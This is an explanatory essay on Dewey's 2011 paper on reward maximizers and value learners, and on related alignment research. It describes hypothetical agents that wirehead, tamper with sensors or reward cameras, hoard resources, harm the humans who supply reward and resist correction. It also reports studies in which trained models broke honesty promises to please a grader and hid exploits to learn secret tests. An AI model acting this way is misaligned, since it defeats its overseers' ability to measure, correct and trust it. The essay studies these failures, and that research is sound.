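# Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value": Reward Maximizers, Observation-Utility Maximizers and Value Learners

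## The 2011 paper and its case against reward maximization

*Learning What to Value* (2011) is a paper by Daniel Dewey about which goals to build into a machine far more capable than its makers. At the time, Dewey worked at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He presented the paper that August at AGI 2011, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View. Springer published it on pages 309 to 314 of the proceedings.

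"Learning What to Value" criticizes reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a designer gives software a numerical reward and the software learns which actions bring more of it. Dewey argued that this method gives a very capable machine the wrong goal, and he proposed machines that learn what to value from evidence.

Dewey cared about such machines in 2011, before any existed, because of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Dewey reasoned that if this intelligence explosion happens, how well human values fare afterward depends on the goals of the resulting agents. A flaw that does no harm in a weak agent's goal could then matter a great deal.

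### Agents, histories and machines

In each cycle, Dewey's agent takes an action, which is any output it sends into the world, and then receives an observation, which is any input it gets back. The full record of actions and observations is the agent's interaction history, and h is a history that runs to the end of the agent's life, at step m. A utility function assigns a number to every such history, and an agent with that utility function picks the actions that maximize the expected number.

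In the usual mathematical model, an agent and its world interact only through actions and observations, so the world cannot change the agent's decision rule. To describe real hardware, Dewey introduced the agent implementation, a physical machine that carries out an agent's decision rule as long as the world does not damage or alter it. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff stops being an agent implementation when it lands.

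Dewey started from the decision rule of AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight. It drops the hypotheses that its observations contradict, then plans for the highest expected total reward over those that remain. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still use it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, but they point to a second defect. Because AIXI considers only computable environments, none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

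Dewey's change addresses that second defect, and it is easiest to see with two steps left to live. Write a and a′ for the two actions, x and x′ for the observations that follow them, and r and r′ for the rewards those observations contain. AIXI picks the first action by computing

max_a Σ_x max_a′ Σ_x′ (r + r′) · P(x, x′ | past, a, a′)

The inner maximum carries an assumption: whatever happens at the first step, the agent will still be there at the second, choosing the best action available. Dewey's version has one maximum and one sum:

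max_a Σ_x,a′,x′ (r + r′) · P(x, a′, x′ | past, a)

Here the later action a′ has moved inside the probability, so the agent predicts its own next action as it predicts any other event. If the first action wrecks the machine, P can assign a low probability to useful later actions, and the plan scores badly. A self-repair or an upgrade can score well because P can assign useful later actions a high probability.

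This gain in realism depends on P, but Dewey did not say where P comes from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs distributions of this kind over whole "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues found that once an agent predicts its own actions, each action also counts as evidence about anything that resembles the agent. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Dewey's rule conditions on the action in the same way, so it seems to share this feature.

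### The argument against reward

Written out for any number of remaining steps, Dewey's rule for a reward maximizer is: at step k, choose the action a that maximizes

Σ_h (r_k + … + r_m) · P(h | past, a)

The agent values an action by adding up the rewards from now to the end of its life in each possible future, multiplying each total by that future's probability given the past and the action, and summing the results.

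Only the r's have value in this expression, and each r is a number inside an observation, so a reward maximizer's final goal is to observe high numbers. Dewey thought this was true of reinforcement learning in general, which he said can only define "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards".

A reward maximizer pursues human goals only as a means to reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a cleaning robot leaves the floor clean. Clean floors now matter to the robot, but only because someone linked them to button presses. The designer relies entirely on that link to make the robot pursue the human goal.

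How well the link holds depends on what the agent can do. For a robot with limited abilities, cleaning is the easiest way to get the button pressed. A more capable one might press the button itself, or trick the person into seeing a clean floor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, added that when a human gives the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that human. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, shows the basic problem in a grid world, where one tile lets the agent rewrite its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10^16, far more than it could get anywhere else on the grid.

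Dewey's argument implies that we should not count on the obvious remedy, guarding the button, because a guard that people design once has to hold against an agent whose abilities keep growing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends roughly this remedy for wireheading, which means raising the measured signal of success by tampering with it. The paper calls for an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot come to control them. Dewey's objection applies to the second condition.

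Dewey rejected the idea that a machine that has seized its own reward would be harmless, like an inactive drug user. Pleasure sates people and makes them less active, but the sum over future rewards contains no satiation. In an invented example, an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step with 10,000 steps to go, and there is a 1% chance that people switch it off at once. Its expected total is 9,900. A precaution that uses up ten steps of reward but halves the risk raises the total to about 9,940, so the agent takes it and then looks for another. Energy, space, time and freedom from interference all help to keep the reward coming. An agent that rewards itself would therefore go on acquiring them, depriving anyone else who needed them.

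### What the audience made of it

At the conference, Dewey mainly wanted to convey that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly and that the field needed other frameworks. He reported afterward that most people he talked to had understood this, but almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or solvable, and he did not expect many of them to start working on it. Others were already discussing related problems, though. At the same conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and Dewey's draft had already started an online dispute over whether an agent using his first replacement for reward would also manipulate its observations.

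Dewey's 2014 paper, "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle", makes the milder claim that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the wanted behavior becomes more important and more difficult. Dewey argued that later researchers could not set reward design aside, as early ones could, and study only how to achieve arbitrary goals efficiently. Accepting this claim doesn't require believing in an intelligence explosion, and it fits ordinary engineering experience. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, later used the name "reward engineering" for the problem of scoring an agent's behavior so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions.

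### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne: the box and the camera

Dewey's argument is weak at its first step, where he assumed that the agent cares about the number it observes. A designer might answer that the reward is *about* something, such as the state of the floor, and that a good learner will work out what. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Michael Osborne and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, published a paper in *AI Magazine* that answers much of this objection. Cohen and Hutter summarized it in The Conversation, in an article titled *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

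"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (2022) makes the generous assumption that the designer has a magic box that truthfully displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent must learn what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit all its experience equally well. Reward could equal the number on the box, or it could equal the number the camera sees. An agent without strong built-in convictions about such details should give both some credence. If testing them takes little effort, it should do so, for instance by slipping a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper. This rules out the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

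From there the argument follows Dewey's again. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it competes with people for all usable energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* repeats the comparison with an addict and also finds it inadequate, but for a different reason. Heroin impairs the user's thinking, whereas short-circuiting the reward sensor would not impair the agent's planning.

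The argument explicitly assumes that the agent can gain that much power, can beat humans in direct competition, and is willing to run the experiment. Of these conditions, a designer can most plausibly prevent the last. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each action by the worst forecast among the world-models it finds plausible. If one of those models predicts that covering the camera earns no reward because the operators would not be satisfied, the agent assigns that action almost no value and never tries it. Cohen and Hutter call this reassurance informal and inconclusive.

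### Turner's objection

Both arguments concern agents that choose actions *in order to* get reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denied that training with reward produces such agents by default. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward changes the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to run again. He proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the suggestion of pleasure.

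Suppose a human again uses a button to train a robot, this time to put trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot at that moment, which are about recognizing trash, gripping it and finding the can. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, and it considers pressing the button itself. Turner could see no reason why it would go ahead, because thoughts about getting button presses have not led to reward before and so have not been strengthened. A robot that now cares about tidying can also foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to stop tidying, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

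Certain reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that the proofs assume an agent that tries everything, including every fatal action, and that no real system explores like that. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the trained agent will value reward, either. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people who care about food and friends and use contraception.

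Turner concedes that AIXI is a reward maximizer by definition, and he expects it to kill its makers and wirehead forever unless its reward is something like a constant. But he doubts that any trained system tends toward AIXI as its limit. Genewein and colleagues allow for more similarity. They suggest that large-scale pretraining may roughly approximate AIXI's predictive half, and they consider it an open question how far models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning acquire the planning half.

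Dewey's conclusion holds for any agent that follows his formula. Turner showed that training a system with reward does not imply that the system follows the formula. Experiments can address whether training produces such an agent.

### Evidence from trained language models

Turner has since given up part of his argument, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A robot that learns from scratch has no concept of reward early on, so it has no reward-directed thoughts for training to strengthen. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that both reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward and tampers with the reward signal to get it.

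The most direct test so far comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model that seeks a high score and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader, the program that scores outputs, rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents covered only the preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

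The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
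| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader likes honesty is what changed its behavior. The early checkpoint changed much less, and both sets of documents made it more honest than before, perhaps just because they mentioned promises so often. Deference to the grader also tended to grow over the run on coding-style choices with no moral content. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, training on reward hacks raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

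These results support Dewey's premise that observed reward is the final goal more than Turner's essay would have led one to expect, but they do not establish it. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes a model that tries to please the grader in order to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they have no power over it, whereas Dewey's agent would keep guarding its reward for as long as it ran. The late checkpoint also did what it believed the grader would like, which falls well short of taking control of the grader.

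The premise that capable agents find ways around the engineered link is better supported. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model on that test setup. Most such cases are reward hacking in the broad sense, where a model exploits a badly specified measure without tampering with the measuring apparatus. Dewey's premise covers both exploitation and tampering, since either way the agent raises its score without achieving the human goal.

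Evidence on how far reward hacking generalizes is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, build on a 2025 Anthropic finding that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned hacks, sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, and otherwise changed very little. It pursued reward when reward was fairly easy to get. An agent that fortifies its camera against asteroids is very different, largely because it plans much further ahead. The sum in Dewey's formula runs to step m, the end of the agent's life, and the drive to gather resources comes from the distant terms. Cohen and Hutter address the same long horizon when they suggest that policymakers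 could perhaps ban artificial agents that use heavy computation to plan far ahead in settings where people are present.

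## The observation-utility maximizer

Dewey's first replacement for the reward maximizer keeps the planning rule and changes what the agent scores. At step k, an observation-utility maximizer chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_h U(h) · P(h | past, a)

The observation-utility maximizer uses U(h), a single score for the whole history h, in place of the reward maximizer's sum of future rewards. The designers write the observation-utility function U into the machine in advance, so the environment supplies the observations in h but not the score.

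The new design includes the old one as a special case, because U could add up the rewards recorded in h. Switching to the new design therefore achieves nothing unless the designers also choose a better U.

### What the utility function must contain

A person who wants a clean room cares about the room. The machine has only a record of what it did and what its sensors reported, so U has to work back from the record to the room. That takes an inference from sensor readings to the state of the world, an estimate of how reliable the readings are, and a ranking of the possible outcomes. If w stands for an outcome in the world and V(w) for how good it is, then

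U(h) = Σ_w V(w) · P(w | h)

The probability P(w | h) reflects both what the agent infers from its observations and how reliable it estimates them to be. A reading of "clean" should be strong evidence if the sensor has worked well so far, and almost no evidence if h shows that the agent has just put tape over the lens.

The ranking V is hard to write down for any goal more ambitious than a clean room. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) modeled an advanced AI's goals as a utility function over states of affairs, citing Dewey for this model. They surveyed the psychological literature and concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values.

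### Rewriting the goal, the memories or the sensors

An agent that understands how it works could replace U with a function that gives every history the top score. Dewey argued that it would not, because it compares possible futures using its current U, not the replacement. If the robot rewrote U, it would stop keeping rooms clean and they would get dirty, so its current U gives that future a low score.

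The same reasoning applies to false memories. A robot could write into its memory that the room is clean, but this would not change h, which records what the robot actually did and observed. The edit would only make the robot's later actions less useful, and P can predict this.

Dewey allowed an exception for a U that assigns value directly to self-alteration, but there are others. For example, if someone credibly offers to keep a thousand rooms clean in exchange for the robot giving up its goal, accepting scores higher under the current U. So the argument shows only that the agent won't rewrite U to get a better score from the new function.

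Sensors are a harder case, because tampering with them changes the true record, so the observations in h actually read "clean" afterward. Dewey's answer was that h will also contain evidence of the tampering, and given that evidence, a properly designed U will no longer treat the readings as reliable. This argument depends on U being designed well, while the arguments about goals and memories hold equally well for a bad U.

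An invented example shows the difference. A robot can either clean a room or cover its sensor. Cleaning leaves the room clean with probability 0.8, and the uncovered sensor reports the room's state accurately. The covered sensor always reads "clean", but the room is then clean with probability only 0.1. The reward is 1 for a reading of "clean" and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent maximizes | Value of cleaning | Value of covering the sensor | Choice |
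|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 1 | Cover |
| A sound U | 0.8 | 0.1 | Clean |
| A U that trusts the sensor | 0.8 | 1 | Cover |

The sound U discounts the sensor's reading when the history includes the action "cover the sensor". The discount does not have to be exact. If U wrongly gave a 50% chance that the room is clean when the covered sensor reads "clean", the robot would still clean, since 0.5 is less than 0.8. But a capable agent has many ways to interfere with a sensor, and it chooses the action with the highest score. U therefore has to keep the estimate below 0.8 for every kind of interference, including kinds its designers never thought of.

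### The draft and its critics

In spring 2011 Dewey circulated a draft that called the agent an "O-maximizer". He conceded in it that O-maximizers have no characteristic behavior, because the class includes every possible agent. For any agent A, we can define a utility function U that assigns 1 to each history in which every action is the one A would have taken, and 0 to all others. An O-maximizer with that function behaves exactly like A. A critic objected that the utility function plays no part in the choice, since A has to choose the action before anyone can label it with a 1. That is true, but the construction is still a useful warning that we can't predict anything from the name "O-maximizer" until someone specifies U.

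Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that every O-maximizer is also a reward maximizer. If all rewards before the last step are 0, and the last reward is the utility that the O-maximizer expects given the full history, the two agents make the same choices, so Dewey's case against reward should apply to both. Dewey replied that a reward is part of an observation and comes from the environment, so defining a utility as a reward does not make it one.

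I think this reply succeeds.

Reward maximizers are dangerous because they can tamper with the source of their reward, and Hibbard's stipulated reward has no such source. However, an engineer could mistakenly build something like this conversion by having a separate device compute U and send the result to the agent as an input. An agent that maximizes this input is a reward maximizer, however good U is.

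In a newsgroup thread also titled *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch argued that every real implementation needs hardware to calculate the expected value, and so can be viewed as two machines, a calculator and a chooser that picks actions to maximize the calculator's output. He argued that the agent can alter the calculator whether the designers count it as part of the agent or part of the environment. Dewey granted that an O-maximizer may have this option, but asked why it would use it, since altering the calculator does not bring about a world that scores well under the current U.

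The answer depends on how the chooser works. Suppose the robot could swap its calculator for one that always outputs 1, and that the room would then be clean with probability 0.1. A chooser that feeds predicted histories into today's calculator values the swap at 0.1 and rejects it. A chooser that tries to make the calculator output high numbers later values the swap at 1 and makes it. Dewey's formula describes the first kind. Welch expected practical machines to resemble the second, because he thought that searching through possible futures was unworkable and that real AIs would learn from experience which choices had worked well. Tim Tyler, who had written about similar designs, thought planning was more practical than Welch did. He pointed out that a machine can predict its own future inputs at a high level of abstraction and need not plan at every step.

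Hibbard (2012) later gave a proof that supports Dewey's reply to Welch. *Model-based Utility Functions* considers an agent that chooses both its next action and the program that will make its later choices. The agent scores every option with its present utility function, and changes its program only for a strict improvement. Hibbard proved that such an agent never changes its program. Roughly, the existing program can already choose any action that a new one would choose, so a new program offers no gain. But the proof also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The robot that trades its goal for a thousand clean rooms violates this assumption, because someone else checks its program. The assumption also fails in Welch's objection, which starts from the point that real hardware is part of the environment. The theorem supports Dewey's account of what the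 agent would be motivated to do, but doesn't cover what might happen to the hardware by accident or through someone else's interference.

The theorem applies to any utility function, including one that just returns the reward, so a reward maximizer would keep its goal too. It can alter its inputs instead, so it has no need to change the goal.

Tyler's main worry was about inputs of this kind, a problem Tyler called "fake utility". Tyler asked how anyone could tell a system to maximize temperature and not some proxy or perception of temperature. Dewey acknowledged that the draft's account of wireheading was unconvincing and needed strengthening. This was the most damaging of the three objections. An agent whose U reads a thermometer will heat the thermometer. Judging futures by the current U does not prevent this, because the error is in the current U, and it also gives the agent a reason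 to resist anyone who tries to correct U.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, expresses the same worry mathematically. It places a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action on the world with a program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. The agent sees only the program's output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything the agent likes.

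A reward-seeking agent will have the box show the maximum reward, 1, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, while leaving it alone is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 will use the box by the time p passes about 0.83.

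The result for a goal-seeking agent, which receives no reward, matters more for Dewey's proposal. The agent's fixed utility function gives credit when a sequence of observations meets the goal, and halves the credit for each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to actually reach the goal, but three faked observations would also satisfy the function. It will then use the box once p exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. This agent is in effect an observation-utility maximizer whose U treats its observations as accurate.

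A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself data that it can predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from data it wrote itself. It wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It behaves as designed, but the design gives it no reason to do anything else that people want.

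Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so a deluded agent risks having its code changed. In a simplified case, the reward-seeker's best behavior becomes the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeker has a harder problem, because replacing its observations blinds it to threats. It might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, before turning on the box. Dewey similarly concluded that reward maximizers would seize their reward and then protect it.

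These results do not refute Dewey's argument about sensors. The goal-seeker's utility function takes only observations as input, so the act of reprogramming the box cannot itself affect the utility, whereas Dewey's U takes the whole history, including that action.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's 2012 paper turned this difference into a design. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history, balancing how well q accounts for the observations against how long q is. The utility function then looks at the states of the modeled world:

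u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The formula has the same structure as the sum over outcomes above, except that the agent learns the model that connects its record to the world.

Because the agent has to learn q, its model of the environment, its designers cannot refer to the parts of q directly. Instead, they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find something in its learned model that matches. The agent spends an initial training period learning the model before it switches to the utility function based on this specification. Designers can supply the whole model for a game like chess, but they cannot write a specification at all if they know nothing about the environment. Hibbard expected the method to work in the physical world, where designers' knowledge falls between these extremes.

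Hibbard supported the design with two small examples. One amounts to guessing the state of a light that stays the same for four steps and then takes a random state. The agent gets 1 for each correct guess, and it can override its own view of the light. If it watches the real light, it knows the next state on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it overrode its view, it would be guessing blindly and would average 0.5, so it chooses not to.

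In the other example, the agent cares about a variable that it never sees. It observes two yes-or-no variables that go through a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable, which is the one its utility function refers to. Each step also has a 1% chance of a random disturbance, so the agent has to keep watching to know the hidden variable's state.

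Both examples favor the design because the agent's actions cannot affect the variable it cares about. Its task is to guess, and accurate observations help with that. The examples do not test the design on an agent that has to change the world, such as a cleaning robot, whose utility function could go wrong by matching "clean" to the wrong part of the model.

Hibbard explained in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that the agent also loses its reason to keep watching in a fully predictable world. Once it has learned such a world, it can work out the current state without looking, so accurate sensors bring no extra utility. The same paper found that a utility function based on how satisfied people are would motivate the agent to change people so that they were easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposed scoring future worlds by the values that people hold when the agent begins to act. This resembles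 Dewey's reliance on the current U, with human values in place of the utility function.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepted that the design needs an accurate model, but argued that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but a model can predict every observation so far and still leave the specification ambiguous. In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example, the number on a box and the number a camera sees had always been the same, so a specification that the agent matched to the camera would fit all of its experience.

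### AIXI with a general utility function

Dewey's agent stops at a fixed step m. If it has finitely many possible actions, at least one of them scores as high as any other. If the agent has no last step, a best plan may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing later always yields slightly more, but never pressing yields nothing, so there is no best time to press.

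Cole Wyeth and Hutter extended a version of AIXI that has no fixed last step, so they had to deal with this problem. Mennen (2012), among others, had already proposed giving AIXI a utility function. His *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* shared Dewey's concern that AIXI would hack its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed the mathematics for a broad class of such functions. They require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The button example fails this test because a long history without a press could still end with a utility close to 1 or with none. They proved that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions.

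Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to score histories that break off. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. Under this interpretation, their agent judges a plan by the worst continuation its beliefs allow.

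Whether the agent treats the end of an interaction as death or as ignorance can change its decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction breaks off with probability 1/2. The reward at step t has weight 1/2^t. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if breaking off means death. If it means ignorance, the agent fills in the missing steps with the lowest reward in this environment, which is 1, and the value rises to 4/3. The agent therefore chooses action 1 under the death interpretation and action 2 under the ignorance interpretation, even though its beliefs and the rewards are the same.

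The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate a policy's value from below, getting ever closer, though the remaining error is unknown. The death reading does not guarantee this for every utility function. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether there is a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

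For Dewey's proposal, the existence proof shows that maximizing a general utility function over an unlimited lifetime is a coherent aim. It does not address Welch's concern about hardware, because Wyeth and Hutter keep AIXI's separation between the agent and its environment. It also does not help designers choose a U, because it covers every continuous utility function, including one that scores a covered sensor's readings as if they were accurate.

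## The value learner and its uncertainty over utility functions

Dewey wanted more than a fixed utility function because he did not expect anyone to write a good one in advance. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, shows how such an attempt can fail, using a 2001 proposal by Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognize happy faces and voices, then building a powerful machine to produce as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares expects that machine to make huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. The goal leaves out the figures' size and moral worth, so the machine sacrifices both to make more of them. If the designers require human faces, the machine can drug people. If they also forbid drugs, it can stimulate people's brains directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

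Programmers can train software to recognize cats in a video, even though nobody can write a formal test for cats by hand. Soares wanted a similarly indirect way to specify values, which nobody can formally define by hand either. Dewey had proposed one four years earlier. His value learner starts out uncertain about its goal and treats its experience as evidence about what that goal is.

### The rule

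A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions. At step k it chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_h P1(h | past, a) Σ_U U(h) · P2(U | h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories, and P1 gives their probabilities, as P did in the earlier designs. The inner sum scores each history h by averaging U(h) over all candidate utility functions U, weighting each by P2(U | h), the probability that U is the right function given everything in h.

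Because h includes observations the agent has not yet made, the agent judges each possible future by what it would know about its goal at the end of that future.

Dewey's version in *value loading* uses possible worlds instead of histories. His example is an AI that trusts its programmers completely. A utility function that prefers cake to death has probability 1 of being correct in a world where they have said that cake is better, and probability 0 in a world where they have said that death is better.

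### Evidence about goals

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes value learning from reinforcement learning using the example of an AI whose owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might want to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner cares about something else and uses the word as a clue to it. The value learner gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying "friendly", because the trick makes the word a worse clue.

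To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the owner calls 90% of good actions friendly and 20% of bad ones. If an action is equally likely to be good or bad, a value learner that hears the word raises its probability that the action was good from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If it has tricked the owner into saying the word regardless, the probability stays at 50%. A reward maximizer that scores 1 for hearing the word gets the same score in both cases.

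P2 must discount such tricks, just as a sound U had to discount a covered sensor. One reader of the guide doubted that it could, because the owner's word is the only label the machine gets, and the machine cannot tell the label from the truth. Whether P2 can do this depends on the model behind it. If the model treats the owner's word as an effect of the action being good, then producing the word in some other way does not make the action good. Dewey went further and claimed that an agent with a well-behaved P2 cannot deliberately shift its own probabilities. Later critics disputed this claim.

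In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that starts with a prior over utility functions and updates it using even its rewards as evidence. A chess agent of this kind may not know at first which positions are good, and it infers their utility from the rewards it observes.

### The sandwich drone

A drone must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is at home or at work with equal probability. Its pool contains two utility functions. One gives 1 for delivering to the home and 0 for delivering to the workplace, and the other gives the reverse. Asking the customer reduces utility by 0.1.

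If the drone flies off without asking, it has an even chance of picking the right place, so the plan is worth 0.5. If it asks, it learns which utility function is right and delivers accordingly. Under the weights the drone will have after asking, this plan is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it asks.

Suppose the drone instead judged the future by its present weights of one half each. It could still predict that it would ask, hear "home" and fly there. But by those weights a delivery to the home is worth only 0.5, whatever the customer says, so asking first is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than delivering without asking. The drone would not ask, even though it could predict that asking would get the sandwich to the right place.

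Under Dewey's rule, the drone asks only when it is uncertain enough. If it were 95% sure that the customer was at home, flying there directly would be worth 0.95, more than the 0.9 for asking.

Another reader of *Superintelligence 21* objected that children who infer someone's goal adopt the most likely one, and that an agent that averages over goals will serve none of them well. Averaging can produce awkward compromises, but it also gives the drone a reason to ask its question, which it would lack if it committed to its best guess. London and Mohseni (2025) report a related finding that realistic agents that refine their preferences systematically outperform naive expected utility maximizers.

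### One fixed function after all

The designers choose the pool and P2 before the agent starts, so they could also carry out the inner sum in advance:

Ū(h) = Σ_U U(h) · P2(U | h)

Ū assigns each complete history a number that depends only on that history. Substituting Ū into the value learner's rule gives Σ_h Ū(h) · P1(h | past, a), the rule of an observation-utility maximizer. In the drone example, Ū assigns 0.9 to a history in which the customer names a place and the sandwich arrives there, and −0.1 to one in which the sandwich goes to the other place. It assigns 0.5 to a history in which the drone delivers the sandwich but never learns where the customer was.

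A commenter on Dewey's possible-worlds version also observed that the weighted sum is "really just a complicatedly-written utility function". Conversely, an observation-utility maximizer is a value learner with only one utility function in its pool.

The value learner's goal never changes, although its beliefs about what the goal requires do. Bostrom illustrated this with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper inside, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever values the paper describes. The AI may revise its guesses about those values many times, but its goal stays the same. The agent has no more reason to rewrite Ū than to rewrite any other U, and it will resist correction just as firmly if Ū is wrong.

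A value learner therefore gives designers a new way to specify a goal. They have to say how the agent could find out where the customer is, or what people value, but they don't need to know the answer themselves.

### What the designer still has to supply

In the published abstract, Dewey claims that value learners can learn any initially unknown utility function so long as their designers give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. In *value loading*, he listed the parts that remain hard: how to represent the possible worlds and the utility functions over them, what it means for a utility function to be "correct" (for instance, true or believed by humans), how to assign the probability that it is correct, and how to add different utility functions together. He considered predicting the world from evidence to be mostly the classic problem of AI, which many people already study.

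The agent can learn only utility functions that are in its pool of candidates. If none of them is adequate, more evidence just shifts probability among inadequate ones.

P2 is harder to get right than P1. If P1 predicts rain and the day is dry, the agent's next observation shows the error. Observations can't reveal errors in P2 in the same way, because P2 itself determines what each observation implies about the goal. If a drone's P2 causes it to interpret "home" as "work", it will deliver every sandwich to the wrong place and count each delivery as a success.

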